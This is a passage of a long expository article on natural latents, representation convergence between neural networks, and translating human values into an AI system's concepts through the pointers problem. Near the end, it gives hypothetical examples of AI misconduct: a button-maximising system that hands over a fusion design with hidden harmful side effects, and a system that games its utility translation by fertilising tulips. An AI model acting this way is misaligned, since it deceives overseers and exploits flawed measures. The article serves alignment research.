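Alice can translate a single concept without the agreement theorem. Any of her latents with a scope of two or more observables is a redund over two of them, so every mediator Bob might use determines it, however he organises his model. If Bob has also condensed the data, the theorem lets her narrow down which of his latents to look at. For example, she can find vigour among his latents for height and leaves, and ignore the ones that concern only colour.

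But she can't expect his individual latents to match hers. Suppose Alice's latent for height and leaves is the vigour, $A$. Bob's could instead record whether the tosses $A$ and $S$ came out the same, which groups the large plants of one species with the small plants of the other. His condensation is also perfect, because height and leaves each determine his latent, and he can recover the vigour by combining it with the species. Yet the two latents share no information. The theorem guarantees only that Alice's vigour and species together are equivalent to Bob's grouping and species together. *Elementary Condensation* describes the agreement as cumulative because two representations may distribute the same information differently across the levels. Condensation allows many overlapping concepts, but it doesn't guarantee the one-to-one translation that a single natural latent provides.

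### From condensations to natural latents and back

Two researchers worked out the connection between the theories in March 2026. They call a condensation approximate to within $\epsilon$ if its score exceeds the minimum by at most $\epsilon$ bits on every question. Such a condensation yields a weak natural latent for every set of two or more observables. To build it, Alice collects all her latents whose scopes include at least two observables from the set. For height, colour and leaves, these are the species and the vigour, which make up the weak natural latent $(S,A)$ found earlier. If she loses any one observable, she can still recover each collected latent from another in its scope. The remaining latents each concern at most one observable in the set, so they can't relate two of them. The mediation error and each weak redundancy error are at most $\epsilon$.

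A strong natural latent requires more. Alice collects only the latents whose scopes include every observable in the set. These form an approximate strong natural latent if they nearly determine every latent that concerns at least two, but not all, of the set's observables. Height and colour pass this test with species as their latent, and height and leaves pass it with $(S,A)$. The three observables together fail it, because species carries no information about vigour.

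The reverse construction starts with a strong natural latent $\Lambda$ whose errors are at most $\epsilon$. Alice gives $\Lambda$ the largest scope, files each observable under its own scope, and leaves the rest empty. For any question $W$, the score is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\chi(W) &= H(\Lambda) + \sum_{i \in W} H(X_i \mid \Lambda) \\
&\le H(\Lambda) + H(X_W \mid \Lambda) + \epsilon \\
&= H(X_W) + H(\Lambda \mid X_W) + \epsilon \\
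&\le H(X_W) + 2\epsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The error doubles because the first inequality uses mediation and the second uses redundancy. In the exact case, this makes the uniqueness of natural latents a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. No scope is larger than the full set, so the two agents' latents for that scope must determine each other without any other latents.

This construction can't start from a weak natural latent, because the secret shares have one but have no perfect condensation. In a perfect condensation, any latent that concerned two shares would have to be a function of each, and so would be constant. That leaves only a separate notebook for each share, so a question about all three takes 6.97 bits when 4.64 would be enough. Putting $(s,r)$ in one notebook fixes that, but a question about a single share then takes 4.64 bits instead of 2.32.

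### When no single observation is enough

Most real concepts also fail to meet the perfect conditions, though not as badly. For instance, one roll of a die gives little information about its bias, even though every roll is within the bias's scope. Eisenstat's *Research Directions in Condensation* therefore proposes "almost perfect condensation", which requires only that a large enough part of a latent's scope nearly determines it. The latents must also approximately satisfy the Bayes net condition, and there can't be too many of them.

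His example has many dice, each with its own unknown bias. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, one from each of two different dice. The scope of the latent for a die's bias is all the observations that die contributed to. No single observation determines a bias, but many together can, provided each die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones.

How closely two agents' latents then match depends on how different the scopes are. If any two scopes in each agent's model differ by enough observables, Eisenstat expects the latents to match one-to-one. If this holds for only one agent, each of that agent's latents matches a group of the other's. If it holds for neither, a small set of one agent's latents still determines each latent of the other. He has described these results only informally so far and would like less artificial examples of where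 they apply.

The requirement that scopes differ is hardest to meet when concepts come in many similar sizes, as with a tree in a picture and one of its larger branches. Eisenstat's simplest case is a random walk, which moves up or down by one unit at each step. Given the walk's position at some moment, the parts before and after it are independent. One person can therefore use that position as a latent, then choose a new moment within each part, and so on. Another person can do the same with different moments. Neither person's latents have exact counterparts among the other's, but a few of one person's positions usually give a confident estimate of any one of the other's.

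Eisenstat has also asked how these looser conditions relate to the conditioned score, and later work partly answered the question. Low scores imply that the latents are nearly recoverable and nearly satisfy the Bayes net condition, but they don't indicate how many latents there are. Getting low scores from the looser conditions requires a stronger form of recoverability.

Eisenstat's 2025 paper doesn't provide an algorithm for finding a good condensation, and trying every scope becomes impossible as the number of observables grows. Three observables have seven possible scopes, ten have 1,023, and 1,000 die rolls, each treated as a separate observable, would have about $10^{301}$.

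## Finding natural latents in data and in neural networks

Alice already had a candidate latent, species, when she checked the two conditions. Someone who starts from a dataset or a trained network usually has no candidate and can't try every possibility. Two observables with ten values each allow $2^{100}$ yes/no latents that are deterministic functions of the pair, and allowing noise adds more.

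### Redrawing every observable

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* builds a candidate latent with the same resampling step that served as a possible repair for tiny mixtures. The candidate, $X'$, is the list of values obtained by redrawing each observable given all the others. In the flower field, redrawing a plant's height given its colour keeps the species but tosses $A$ again, and redrawing its colour given its height keeps the species but tosses $B$ again. $X'$ therefore contains the species plus noise unrelated to the plant.

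Two theorems support the method. The first shows that the strong redundancy error of $X'$ limits its mediation error, so only redundancy needs checking. The second shows that if some latent is natural under strong redundancy, the error of $X'$ is at most a weighted sum of that latent's errors, with weights of 9 and 7. A large error for $X'$ therefore rules out any latent with small errors. Any two of the three secret shares determine the third, so redrawing changes nothing and $X'$ is the complete data. One share leaves 2.32 bits of the data unknown, so no latent can have every error below $2.32/16$, or about 0.15 bits.

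The post tests this on 24 noisy measurements of a normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The quantity mediates exactly, but a single measurement predicts it poorly, so its strong redundancy error is 2.139 bits. $X'$ has a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits, so the construction matches the known latent without using any knowledge of it. But it is a weak way to rule out alternatives here, because it excludes only latents whose errors are all below about 0.13 bits. Dividing the measurements into three groups of eight helps more, reducing the known quantity's redundancy error to 0.78 bits.

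The proof needs at least three observables. The post predicts that a version for two would work, but the pair of alarms that is a counterexample to the resampling lemma is also a counterexample to that version. The method also needs the distribution of each observable given the rest. For photographs, this requires a model that can fill in a missing region with the right probabilities. The discussion below the post describes the method's main use more modestly than the post does, as a way for someone designing a toy environment to confirm that no better latent exists.

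### Using the observables as candidates

A quicker test checks whether observed variables can serve as latents for one another. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Suppose each species in the flower field also has two scents of its own, and a separate coin toss decides which one each plant has. Height, colour and scent then pass the test, because each reveals the species and they share no other information. A hundred variables form 161,700 triples, which a computer can check easily if each variable has few values.

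Three unrelated variables also pass the test, so a triple is worth reporting only if its variables share some information. The test misses any latent that no single variable reveals. For example, three variables might be readings of a hidden fair bit, each independently wrong 11% of the time. Any two of them share 0.29 bits, and knowing the third leaves 0.09 bits of that unexplained, so the triple fails the test. Once a triple passes approximately, the post's next step is to compute the deterministic constraint that links the variables, but no one has a usable method for this yet.

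Causal states, which the physicist James Crutchfield introduced for time series, group together histories that give the same probabilities for everything that happens next. The same method works for any two observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, by grouping values of $X_1$ that give the same probabilities for $X_2$. Heights of 30 and 50 centimetres both predict red or pink with equal probability, so they belong in the same group, and grouping the heights this way recovers the species. The group always mediates exactly between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because it keeps everything in $X_1$ that helps to predict $X_2$.

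When heights are grouped by what they predict about colour, the resulting class need not be a redund. In the south field, the proportion of red tulips is different at every height, so each height gets its own class. Knowing a tulip's colour then leaves 0.28 bits of uncertainty about its class. To detect this, we can also group colours by what they predict about height. An exact natural latent exists if and only if each grouping determines the other.

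Carol's coin gives a worse result. Each possible number of heads in the first batch of 1,000 flips leads to a slightly different prediction about the second, so there are 1,001 classes, with 10 bits of entropy, but the batches share only 3.9 bits. Most of the classes' detail is chance variation that can't be recovered from the second batch. Merging classes with nearly the same predictions would help, but someone would have to choose how similar the predictions must be. That choice is always necessary with real data, because sampling error makes every pair of predictions look at least slightly different.

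### Searching for the smallest error

A more general approach treats the latent's rule, $P[\Lambda \mid X_1,X_2]$, as a table of numbers and adjusts them until the sum of the errors stops falling. The table has four free numbers for two bits and a latent with two values, and 18 when both observables and the latent each have three values.

Alfred and Jeremy's comparison of noisy and deterministic latents relied on this kind of search. With three-valued observables, a few of the differences between the two kinds of latent were unusually large because the search had stopped at a poor latent that no small change could improve. The problem got "quickly much worse" as the number of values increased. Such a search can prove that a good latent exists, because anyone can measure the errors of the one it found, but a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists.

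*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* offers a simpler target. Suppose $\Lambda$ is a function of $n$ observables and has an entropy of $k$ bits. Write $T$ for the mediation error of a constant, which is fixed by the data. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mediation error} &= T + k - \sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda),\\
\text{sum of redundancy errors} &= nk - \sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda).
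\end{aligned}$$

At a fixed entropy, increasing the summed information reduces both kinds of error by the same amount. In the flower field example, the species, the toss $A$ and a record of whether $A$ and $B$ match all have 1 bit of entropy. Their summed information is 2, 1 and 0 bits respectively, so the species has no errors and the record has the largest.

A single number, $k$, sets the trade-off between mediation and redundancy, and the searcher can vary it. Comparing two candidates requires only their entropies and their information about each observable separately, not the joint distribution of all $n$ observables. The post says that this is likely to be easier to compute, but it reports no trial. A program that climbs towards a higher sum can still get stuck at a function that is only locally optimal, because each information term is a convex function of the latent's rule.

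The post also proposes replacing a noisy latent with the best function whose entropy exactly equals the information the latent carries about the observables. If the function preserves the latent's information about each observable and about all of them together, its errors stay small. Sometimes no such function exists. The latent that copied one of two fair bits 1% of the time carries 0.01 bits of information about them, but if the bits disagree 1% of the time, every non-constant function of the pair has at least 0.045 bits of entropy.

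### Estimating the errors from samples

All of these procedures require calculating probabilities or entropies. For the normal distributions in the resampling test, a covariance matrix is enough. This is much harder for photographs and text. A greyscale patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has $2^{512}$ possible values, and a ten-word passage from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about $10^{47}$.

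Counting frequencies is misleading here because it makes any latent look like a redund. If a million patches are all different, each appears once, with one value of the latent. The counts then suggest that the patch determines the latent perfectly, even if the latent is the toss of an unrelated coin.

A trained predictor avoids this error. If a classifier guesses $\Lambda$ from $X_1$, its average logarithmic loss on new data estimates an upper bound on $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$, however crude the classifier is. So redundancy is testable, at least for latents with few values. Mediation is harder to test. An experimenter can rule out a proposed mediator but can't confirm one without further assumptions about the data, because that requires showing that no relation remains between $X_1$ and $X_2$ once $\Lambda$ is known. A good predictor can expose a remaining relation, but a predictor that finds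 nothing may just be too weak. For example, if $X_2$ were an encrypted copy of $X_1$, ordinary methods would find no relation between the two strings.

### Content shared between two views

Causal representation learning, which tries to recover the variables that generated a dataset, makes such assumptions explicit. One family of its theorems concerns two views of the same thing, such as a photograph and an altered copy:

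$$X_1 = g_1(c, s_1), \qquad X_2 = g_2(c, s_2).$$

The content $c$ is the same in both views, while the styles $s_1$ and $s_2$ can differ. The theorems typically assume that $g_1$ and $g_2$ are smooth and invertible, and that style varies enough that only content matches in every pair of views. Two encoders, one for each view, learn to produce the same output while keeping it as informative as possible. With unlimited data and perfect training, the output is an invertible function of $c$.

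The output is a redund because either view is enough to compute it, and the most informative such output is the largest redund. Recovering the content "up to an invertible function" leaves the same freedom as relabeling a natural latent's values. But the theorems assume redundancy, since each view determines the content exactly, and not all of them require mediation. For example, if an altered photograph keeps some of the original's lighting, the two styles remain correlated after the content is known. The encoders can still recover the content, but it doesn't explain everything the views have in common.

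These theorems are also fragile because they assume an exact match. The heights of fathers and sons, for example, are correlated but don't match exactly, so there is no content to recover. Wentworth and Lorell's theory allows such cases and measures in bits how far they fall short. However, the identifiability theorems specify what to train and what the training will recover, which the natural latent conditions don't.

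Neither kind of theorem shows that ordinary training recovers the variables behind the data. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for comparing representations or extracting concepts from them implicitly assume that a shared process generated the data and that learning inverts that process.

### Checking a trained network

A reader of the resampling post asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's family of language models. The reply was to find an internal signal by whatever method works, then check whether it satisfies the natural latent conditions over some choice of variables. Whether to check by sampling data or by analysing the network's mechanism was "a big open question".

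The choice of variables matters because a network's activations are normally a fixed function of its input, so redundancy holds trivially when the whole input is given. A meaningful test has to divide the input, for instance into the left and right halves of a photograph. The test is then whether each half alone is enough to work out the activations, and whether the activations account for what the halves have in common.

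The experiments on convergence between networks instead test whether separately trained networks treat the same items as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. Their main evidence used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model. The average fraction of neighbours the two lists shared, called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, rose as the language models improved.

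*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more items to choose neighbours from. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The lower scores are still well above chance. In contrast, the overlap between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. The trend with better language models also weakened in the larger collection, and it levelled off for recent models even in the original setup.

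Their explanation is that a small collection contains few similar items, so the two models' nearest neighbours are more likely to match. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in both models is the only other car. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it can be a caption about the same make. When the neighbourhood was set to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) similarly reports much stronger alignment between the centres of clusters than inside them.

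Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found problems with the similarity measures. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items give even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Reporting the best match between any two layers inflates the score further, since two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items were paired, recomputing the score each time, and counting only similarity beyond what shuffled data usually produced.

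After this correction, agreement about which items are neighbours survived, but most of the convergence in the whole arrangement, including the distances between items, disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trends in centred kernel alignment, SVCCA and Procrustes distance largely vanish, while those in three neighbour-based measures remain. Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is 1% of the collection, a large enough share that the agreement could reflect only broad categories.

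### Why similar representations need not be natural

A similarity score compares two networks' latents, while naturality concerns how a latent relates to two parts of the data, so neither implies the other. If two networks both represent the flowers by height class, their representations match perfectly, but neither is natural. And if a vision model sorts cars mainly by pose while a language model sorts them by make, a car's nearest neighbours differ between the models, even though both may contain enough information to work out the make.

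The theory would predict the broad agreement between vision and language if a picture and its caption both reveal an object's category but only the picture reveals its pose, because pose then can't be a redund over the two. More detailed captions should then produce more detailed agreement, but Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not close the gap. This is evidence against missing information in the captions being the whole explanation, though it isn't decisive, since a model can represent a detail that has little effect on which inputs it represents as similar.

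Shared architecture is another possible cause of similarity. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied systems that predict how a scene will change after an action, using image encoders with fixed weights. In five simulated control tasks, systems built on transformer encoders became more like a reference system that also used a transformer. A system built on ResNet, an older convolutional design, became less like them. This suggests that prediction alone does not determine what the systems represent.

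*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a correlation doesn't settle what a representation is about, which would be a problem even if the architectures were unrelated. In the flower field, an activation that is high for every tulip is also high for every plant under a metre tall, so two networks could both have it while one tracked species and the other size. The networks would differ only on a plant that breaks the pattern, such as a giant tulip.

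Researchers also disagree about what the networks would be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share a semantic structure, but argues that representations could not approach the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not a representation. Huh and colleagues describe a more specific endpoint, in which the dot product of two events' vectors reproduces how much more often the events occur together than chance would predict. Even if every network reached that endpoint, they would agree on the space of meanings but not on its axes, like the two psychologists with their rotated factors, because rotating the whole space doesn't change the dot products.

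### Convergence on human-scale data

Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for the wavelengths that human eyes detect. Language models learn from what people thought worth writing down. Both kinds of data cover the parts of the world that people choose to record, at the same scale, so networks could converge on human categories even if not every capable learner would find them. A network trained only on protein folding or simulations of quantum systems might learn categories that have no counterpart in image or language models.

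Training on everything at once to average out the peculiarities of each dataset would still leave data shaped by human choices, because people built the telescopes and scanners that would supply the additional data and decided where to point them. It's also unclear whether categories from different scales would merge into one scheme. Physicists still use separate descriptions at different scales, and the limits that connect them are often not smooth.

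Wentworth answers that some summaries depend on the physical system and not on the observer. Once a gas in a closed container has settled, its energy, volume and number of particles are all that helps to predict its later behaviour, whether the observer is a person or an alien. The calculation for gas temperature supports a limited version of this claim, in which two observers who each measure a large enough chunk of the gas will find nearly the same latent, however their minds work. But temperature explains little of what an observer measures when it tracks a few individual atoms over very short times.

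Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents agree on observables, and their theorem doesn't determine which observables a mind will have. The assumption is easier to satisfy for an AI system trained on human photographs and text, because people selected the data. The resulting convergence may therefore be useful even if it reveals little about other possible minds. The assumption becomes less secure if developers train later systems mainly on data that people neither produce nor look at.

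## Transferring values through a translated latent

Suppose Alice, a person, wants Bob, an AI system, to fill a garden with sunflowers. Her wish refers to species, which is a latent in her model. Bob's model has height classes instead, so her wish doesn't refer directly to any variable in it.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that nearly all human values have this form. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Almost nobody cares about the pattern of light on their retinas for its own sake. The inputs to a person's values are therefore latents in that person's model, and an AI system with different latents may have none that correspond to them.

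Asking people to judge pictures of outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone scenes from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide takes place in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include news footage of mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The system may infer that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead is no better, because they would have to predict what each action does, and some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as plans for genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

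Wentworth finds two convictions about values hard to reconcile. The inputs to people's values can't be their own estimates, because people want others to actually be happy, not just to look happy. But the inputs also can't be the complete physical state of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. An AI system that uses a person's model inherits that model's false predictions. If it uses a better model, the things the person values may not exist in it. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to a person's latents, and to work out what "correspond" should mean.

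A closely related problem is ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, approached it from the AI system's side in a December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a picture of it, the video looks normal, but the system's latents may still represent the theft. The task is to get the system to report what its latents contain rather than what a person watching the video would believe. Both problems require a function that takes the system's latents and returns the person's. The translatability theorem gives conditions under which such a function exists.

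### What translation provides

Let $U$ be Alice's utility function, which gives each value of her latent a number for how good it is. In the garden, a sunflower is worth 1 and a tulip 0. If translation is exact, so that $\Lambda^A = g(\Lambda^B)$, then

$$U(\Lambda^A) = U(g(\Lambda^B)) = (U \circ g)(\Lambda^B).$$

The right-hand side uses only Bob's latent. Since $g$ maps the two shorter height classes to "tulip" and the two taller ones to "sunflower", $U \circ g$ assigns 0 to plants of 30 or 50 centimetres and 1 to plants of 150 or 200. Bob can score every plant exactly as Alice would, without having a concept of species.

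The theorem guarantees that $g$ exists if Alice's latent is a redund and Bob's is a mediator. Alice's latent doesn't have to be a mediator, so the guarantee also covers values that depend on far from natural latents. Suppose Carol wins $100 if heads outnumber tails in her first thousand flips. She cares about the median of that batch, which leaves out most of what her two batches have in common. A system that knows only the coin's bias can still estimate her winnings.

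When translation is approximate, let $\delta$ be the uncertainty in bits that Bob's latent leaves about Alice's. By Hellman and Raviv's inequality, Bob's best guess $\hat g(\Lambda^B)$ is wrong at most $\delta/2$ of the time. A wrong guess can misjudge the utility by no more than $R$, the difference between the best and worst values of $U$. So

$$E\,\big|\,U(\Lambda^A) - U(\hat g(\Lambda^B))\,\big| \;\le\; R \cdot P[\hat g(\Lambda^B) \ne \Lambda^A] \;\le\; \frac{R\,\delta}{2}.$$

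The estimate of expected utility is off by at most the same amount. Wentworth and Lorell don't state this bound, but it follows from their theorem in one step.

For Carol's coin, the uncertainty about the median is at most 0.12 bits, so the system guesses wrong at most 6% of the time and misjudges her winnings by at most $6 on average. The sharper bound of 0.058 bits lowers the $6 limit to $2.90, and the actual average error is about $1.30.

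If Bob chooses the plan with the highest estimated utility, that plan can be worse than the best one by up to $R\delta$, because he may overrate the chosen plan by $R\delta/2$ and underrate the best one by as much. This assumes that the bound holds for each plan's outcomes separately.

Most of what people value involves many latents at once, and the effect of translation errors then depends heavily on the form of $U$. Suppose the garden has 100 plants and Bob has a 6% chance of misidentifying the species of each. If Alice wants as many sunflowers as possible, Bob's count is off by at most 6 on average. If she wants every plant to be a sunflower, and the mistakes are independent, Bob misidentifies at least one plant more than 99% of the time.

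The theorem also takes $U$ as given, so someone must write down a utility function before it can be translated from one model to another. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour leaves its utility function badly underdetermined. For example, a person may value the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices can't reveal how much they value it.

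### Finding the function

Alice may know that $g$ exists without knowing what it is, but in the flower field she can find it from examples. Because her latent is a redund, she can work out a plant's species from its height or its colour, then pair the species with the value of Bob's latent for the same plant. Four plants, one from each height class, are enough to determine $g$, even if she doesn't know what Bob's classes mean.

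A neural network's latent can have far too many values for a table, so Alice would have to train a program that generalises from her examples. How hard this is depends on how Bob encodes the information, which entropy doesn't measure. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, their critique of Wentworth's programme, illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a relabelling of values that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If Alice's latent is a string of 300 bits and Bob's is the scrambled version, Bob's latent determines hers exactly, so the conditional entropy is zero and $g$ exists, but no one could feasibly compute it. They argue that people who say different minds learn the same abstractions mean that translating between them would be fairly easy, and that information theory alone can't express this.

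Wentworth replied that he totally agreed, and that encoding had been his main project for the past month. More than two years later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he still listed it as open, because researchers can learn a lot from natural latents about what information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it. A trained network probably doesn't scramble its latents like a cipher, since its own later layers have to use them. That makes the worst case unlikely, but $g$ may still be too complex to learn from a practical number of examples.

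Someone also has to decide which of the network's numbers to treat as $\Lambda^B$. The complete internal state at one step of an accurate prediction is a mediator, so choosing all of it ensures that $g$ exists, but gives $g$ the largest possible input. A small set of activations would make the search easier, but might not be a mediator. Wentworth's update describes a "mind-first" line of research that could help. It looks for general laws about how trained networks store the patterns in their data, and he considers it much less advanced than his work on physical systems. Chan and colleagues thought that existing research on reverse-engineering networks was already making progress here, because someone who understands a network's inputs can test what an activation means by tracing how the network computes it. Wentworth answered that this had worked for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors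 but quickly stopped working in later layers.

A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* was more optimistic for a different reason. A robot controlled by a language model will pass the nearby butter when asked, and nobody had to build a translator first. This is decent evidence that training on human text can produce a usable $g$ for everyday requests. But these are also the requests for which people can easily see whether the system understood. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, a coauthor dismissed attempts to apply the theory directly to language models and said the immediate aim was a basic theory of agency.

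The vault is harder because Alice can't always label the examples correctly. Suppose the camera image and the reading of a scale under the diamond each normally reveal whether the diamond is there. Its presence is then a redund, and Alice can train a translator on ordinary days. Two translators will fit all her examples. One reports whether the diamond is there, and the other reports whether the image and the weight look normal. They differ only if a thief fakes both, and a theft is when Alice most needs the translation. But such a theft never happens in the data that Alice and Bob agree about, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either translator.

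### What the observables leave open

Many of the things people value may not be redunds. Wentworth's examples include whether a smile is genuine and whether someone who disappeared ten years ago went on to live happily. A face and a voice may each reveal happiness in most cases, but a good actor can fake both, and Alice will never observe anything that settles what became of the missing person. Bob may have latents that bear on such questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they determine Alice's latents.

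Another of his examples is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Alice believes that an angry ghost makes her attic creak and her hall turn cold, but both actually happen exactly when the wind is strong. The ghost's mood is a redund, since she can infer it from either the creaking or the cold. Bob's latent is the strength of the wind, which mediates between the creaking and the cold. The translation is perfect, so under $U \circ g$ the ghost counts as happy whenever the weather is calm. The theorem matches the evidence for Alice's latent, but not her belief that the latent is a ghost's mood.

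Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth took the name "pointers problem", argued in the discussion that no outside rule should decide what to do about such cases. People have often found out that something they valued wasn't real, and he thought an AI system should learn to handle this in ways they would endorse. Wentworth agreed that an ideal solution needed this, but he still expected a general method to find most correspondences, provided it could return an error for a concept with no counterpart. In the haunted house example, however, a method based on the theorem would return the wind rather than an error.

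Whether a concept is a redund also depends on how people divide the data. Chan and colleagues consider two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the observables are the two positions, either one reveals the side. If they are instead the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the redundancy is gone. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that the local structure of space strongly favours some divisions, because an agent's senses don't normally mix readings from several distant places. Jenner remained tentatively sceptical, since a centre of mass combines many distant particles and is still reasonable to track.

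Other sceptics accept that some abstractions are natural but doubt that values are among them. One argued in a comment on Wentworth's 2025 update that concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness depend on the architecture of human minds, so an AI system with a different architecture might have no use for them. Chairs raise a similar worry because, as a reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) noted, stools, recliners and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* itself criticises the theory's literature for having too few examples and tying them too loosely to the mathematics. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) makes the more general objection that a system with different means of observation could lack any given abstraction.

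A partial answer is that an AI system also has to predict people. Suppose two friends hear the same jokes in separate rooms and always laugh at the same ones. What makes them laugh is then a redund over their reactions. Any latent that fully explains why the reactions match must determine what makes the friends laugh, even in a system that has no sense of humor. The same reasoning applies to chairs, since people's use of them leaves traces in many places.

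This works only for judgements that people already share and express. The commenter who raised love and humour was more concerned about how people's values would develop as they learned more and reflected, and there is no data on that yet.

### Rare errors and deliberate optimisation

The loss bound contains $R$ because even rare mistakes can cause large losses. Suppose one plant in a thousand is poisonous, and neither height nor colour shows which. Alice's latent now includes both the species and whether the plant is poisonous. It mediates exactly, and each redundancy error is only about 0.011 bits, so it is a very good approximate natural latent. Bob uses height classes, and the best guess from any of them is "harmless", which is right 999 times in 1,000. If a harmless plant is worth 1 to Alice and a poisonous one −1,000,000, the average plant is worth about −999, but Bob's best guess values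 every plant at 1. The average error is therefore about 1,000, which is within the bound of about 5,700 for a range of a million.

Bob can avoid this mistake by keeping the probabilities instead of settling on a best guess:

$$V(\lambda^B) = \sum_{a} P[\Lambda^A = a \mid \Lambda^B = \lambda^B]\; U(a).$$

This gives every plant its correct average value of −999, but only if the probability of the rare case is right. Alice and Bob's agreement about heights and colours doesn't show that it is. If they both believed that one plant in a million was poisonous, $V$ would be about zero.

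Optimisation makes rare errors more common, even when Bob only chooses among existing plants. Suppose a field of 10,000 plants contains 10 of a prize variety, and one value of Bob's latent covers those 10 and 9 others that resemble them. Bob's best guess for all 19 is "prize", which is wrong for only 9 plants in 10,000, and its latent leaves only about 0.002 bits of uncertainty about whether a plant is the prize variety. But if Alice asks for prize plants and Bob picks from those it has labelled "prize", nearly half will be the wrong variety.

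A system that acts on the field can cause worse problems. For example, a fertiliser might make tulips grow to 150 or 200 centimetres and sunflowers to 300 or 400. In a fertilised field, height still determines species and Bob's height class still mediates, so an exact translation still exists, but it differs from the old $g$ because 150 centimetres now means tulip. If Bob keeps using the old $g$, the system can get a perfect score by fertilising a field of tulips. The same $g$ must therefore be right before and after an action, which having a natural latent in both cases does not guarantee.

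Alice could protect herself by including Bob's possible actions in the distribution from the start. If both observables also record whether anyone used fertiliser, then species and fertiliser together form a natural latent over the two kinds of field. Any mediator Bob uses must determine both, and a single $g$ works in every case. To do this in general, Alice would need to foresee everything Bob might do, and an approximate guarantee would again hold only on average. With a thousand equally likely plans, a translator with a 0.1% error rate could always be wrong about one of them, and Bob will choose that plan if the error makes it look better than the rest.

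In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski treats Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes a poor guide once someone optimises for it, as background to the whole subject. He argues that a value function has to be very close to the true one before it is safe to optimise, so an approximation is almost never good enough. Even a perfect model of human judgement would not remove the problem, because a search through enough options will find some that look good to people but aren't.

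The loss bound is much more useful for a system that only reports on a field of plants than for one that rearranges it. A system that answers questions about typical plants stays close to the distribution assumed in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. A system that searches hard for the highest value of $U \circ g$ will tend to leave that distribution, and the bound doesn't limit its errors there.

### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

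Even if Bob could compute $U \circ g$ without error, the theorem does not imply that Bob would act on the result. In the discussion below *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth described an AI system trained to maximise how often a person presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The system may understand exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design whose side effects become obvious only after the button press.

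Another participant concluded that there were two problems, finding the right variables and motivation. An alien might learn from long conversations what people mean by happiness and still not care about it. Wentworth took the pointers problem to include specifying the goal well enough that a system following the specification would do what people meant. Getting the system to follow it was a further task.

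His proposal for that task is to "Retarget the Search". Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes this as finding the components inside an AI system that work like a utility function, and replacing calls to them with calls to the user's values. For Bob, this would mean replacing whatever his planning currently aims at with $U \circ g$. Before this step, *The Plan − 2023 Version* calls for understanding agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, and then looking through the system's concepts for a good target. The 2025 update keeps this plan, and says that Wentworth and Lorell have shifted their main effort from natural latents to finding the next piece of theory, though they don't yet know what it will look like.

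The plan assumes that Bob has a planning process that takes a goal as a separate input. Commenters on the 2025 update disagreed about whether capable minds are built that way. One thought that values are spread messily across all the parts of a mind, so giving it precise new values would be about as hard as writing a new mind. He asked what edit could make a human devote themselves to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Another replied that people can plan quite well for goals they don't hold, which anyone can confirm by imagining some. This suggests that planning and goals are partly separable.

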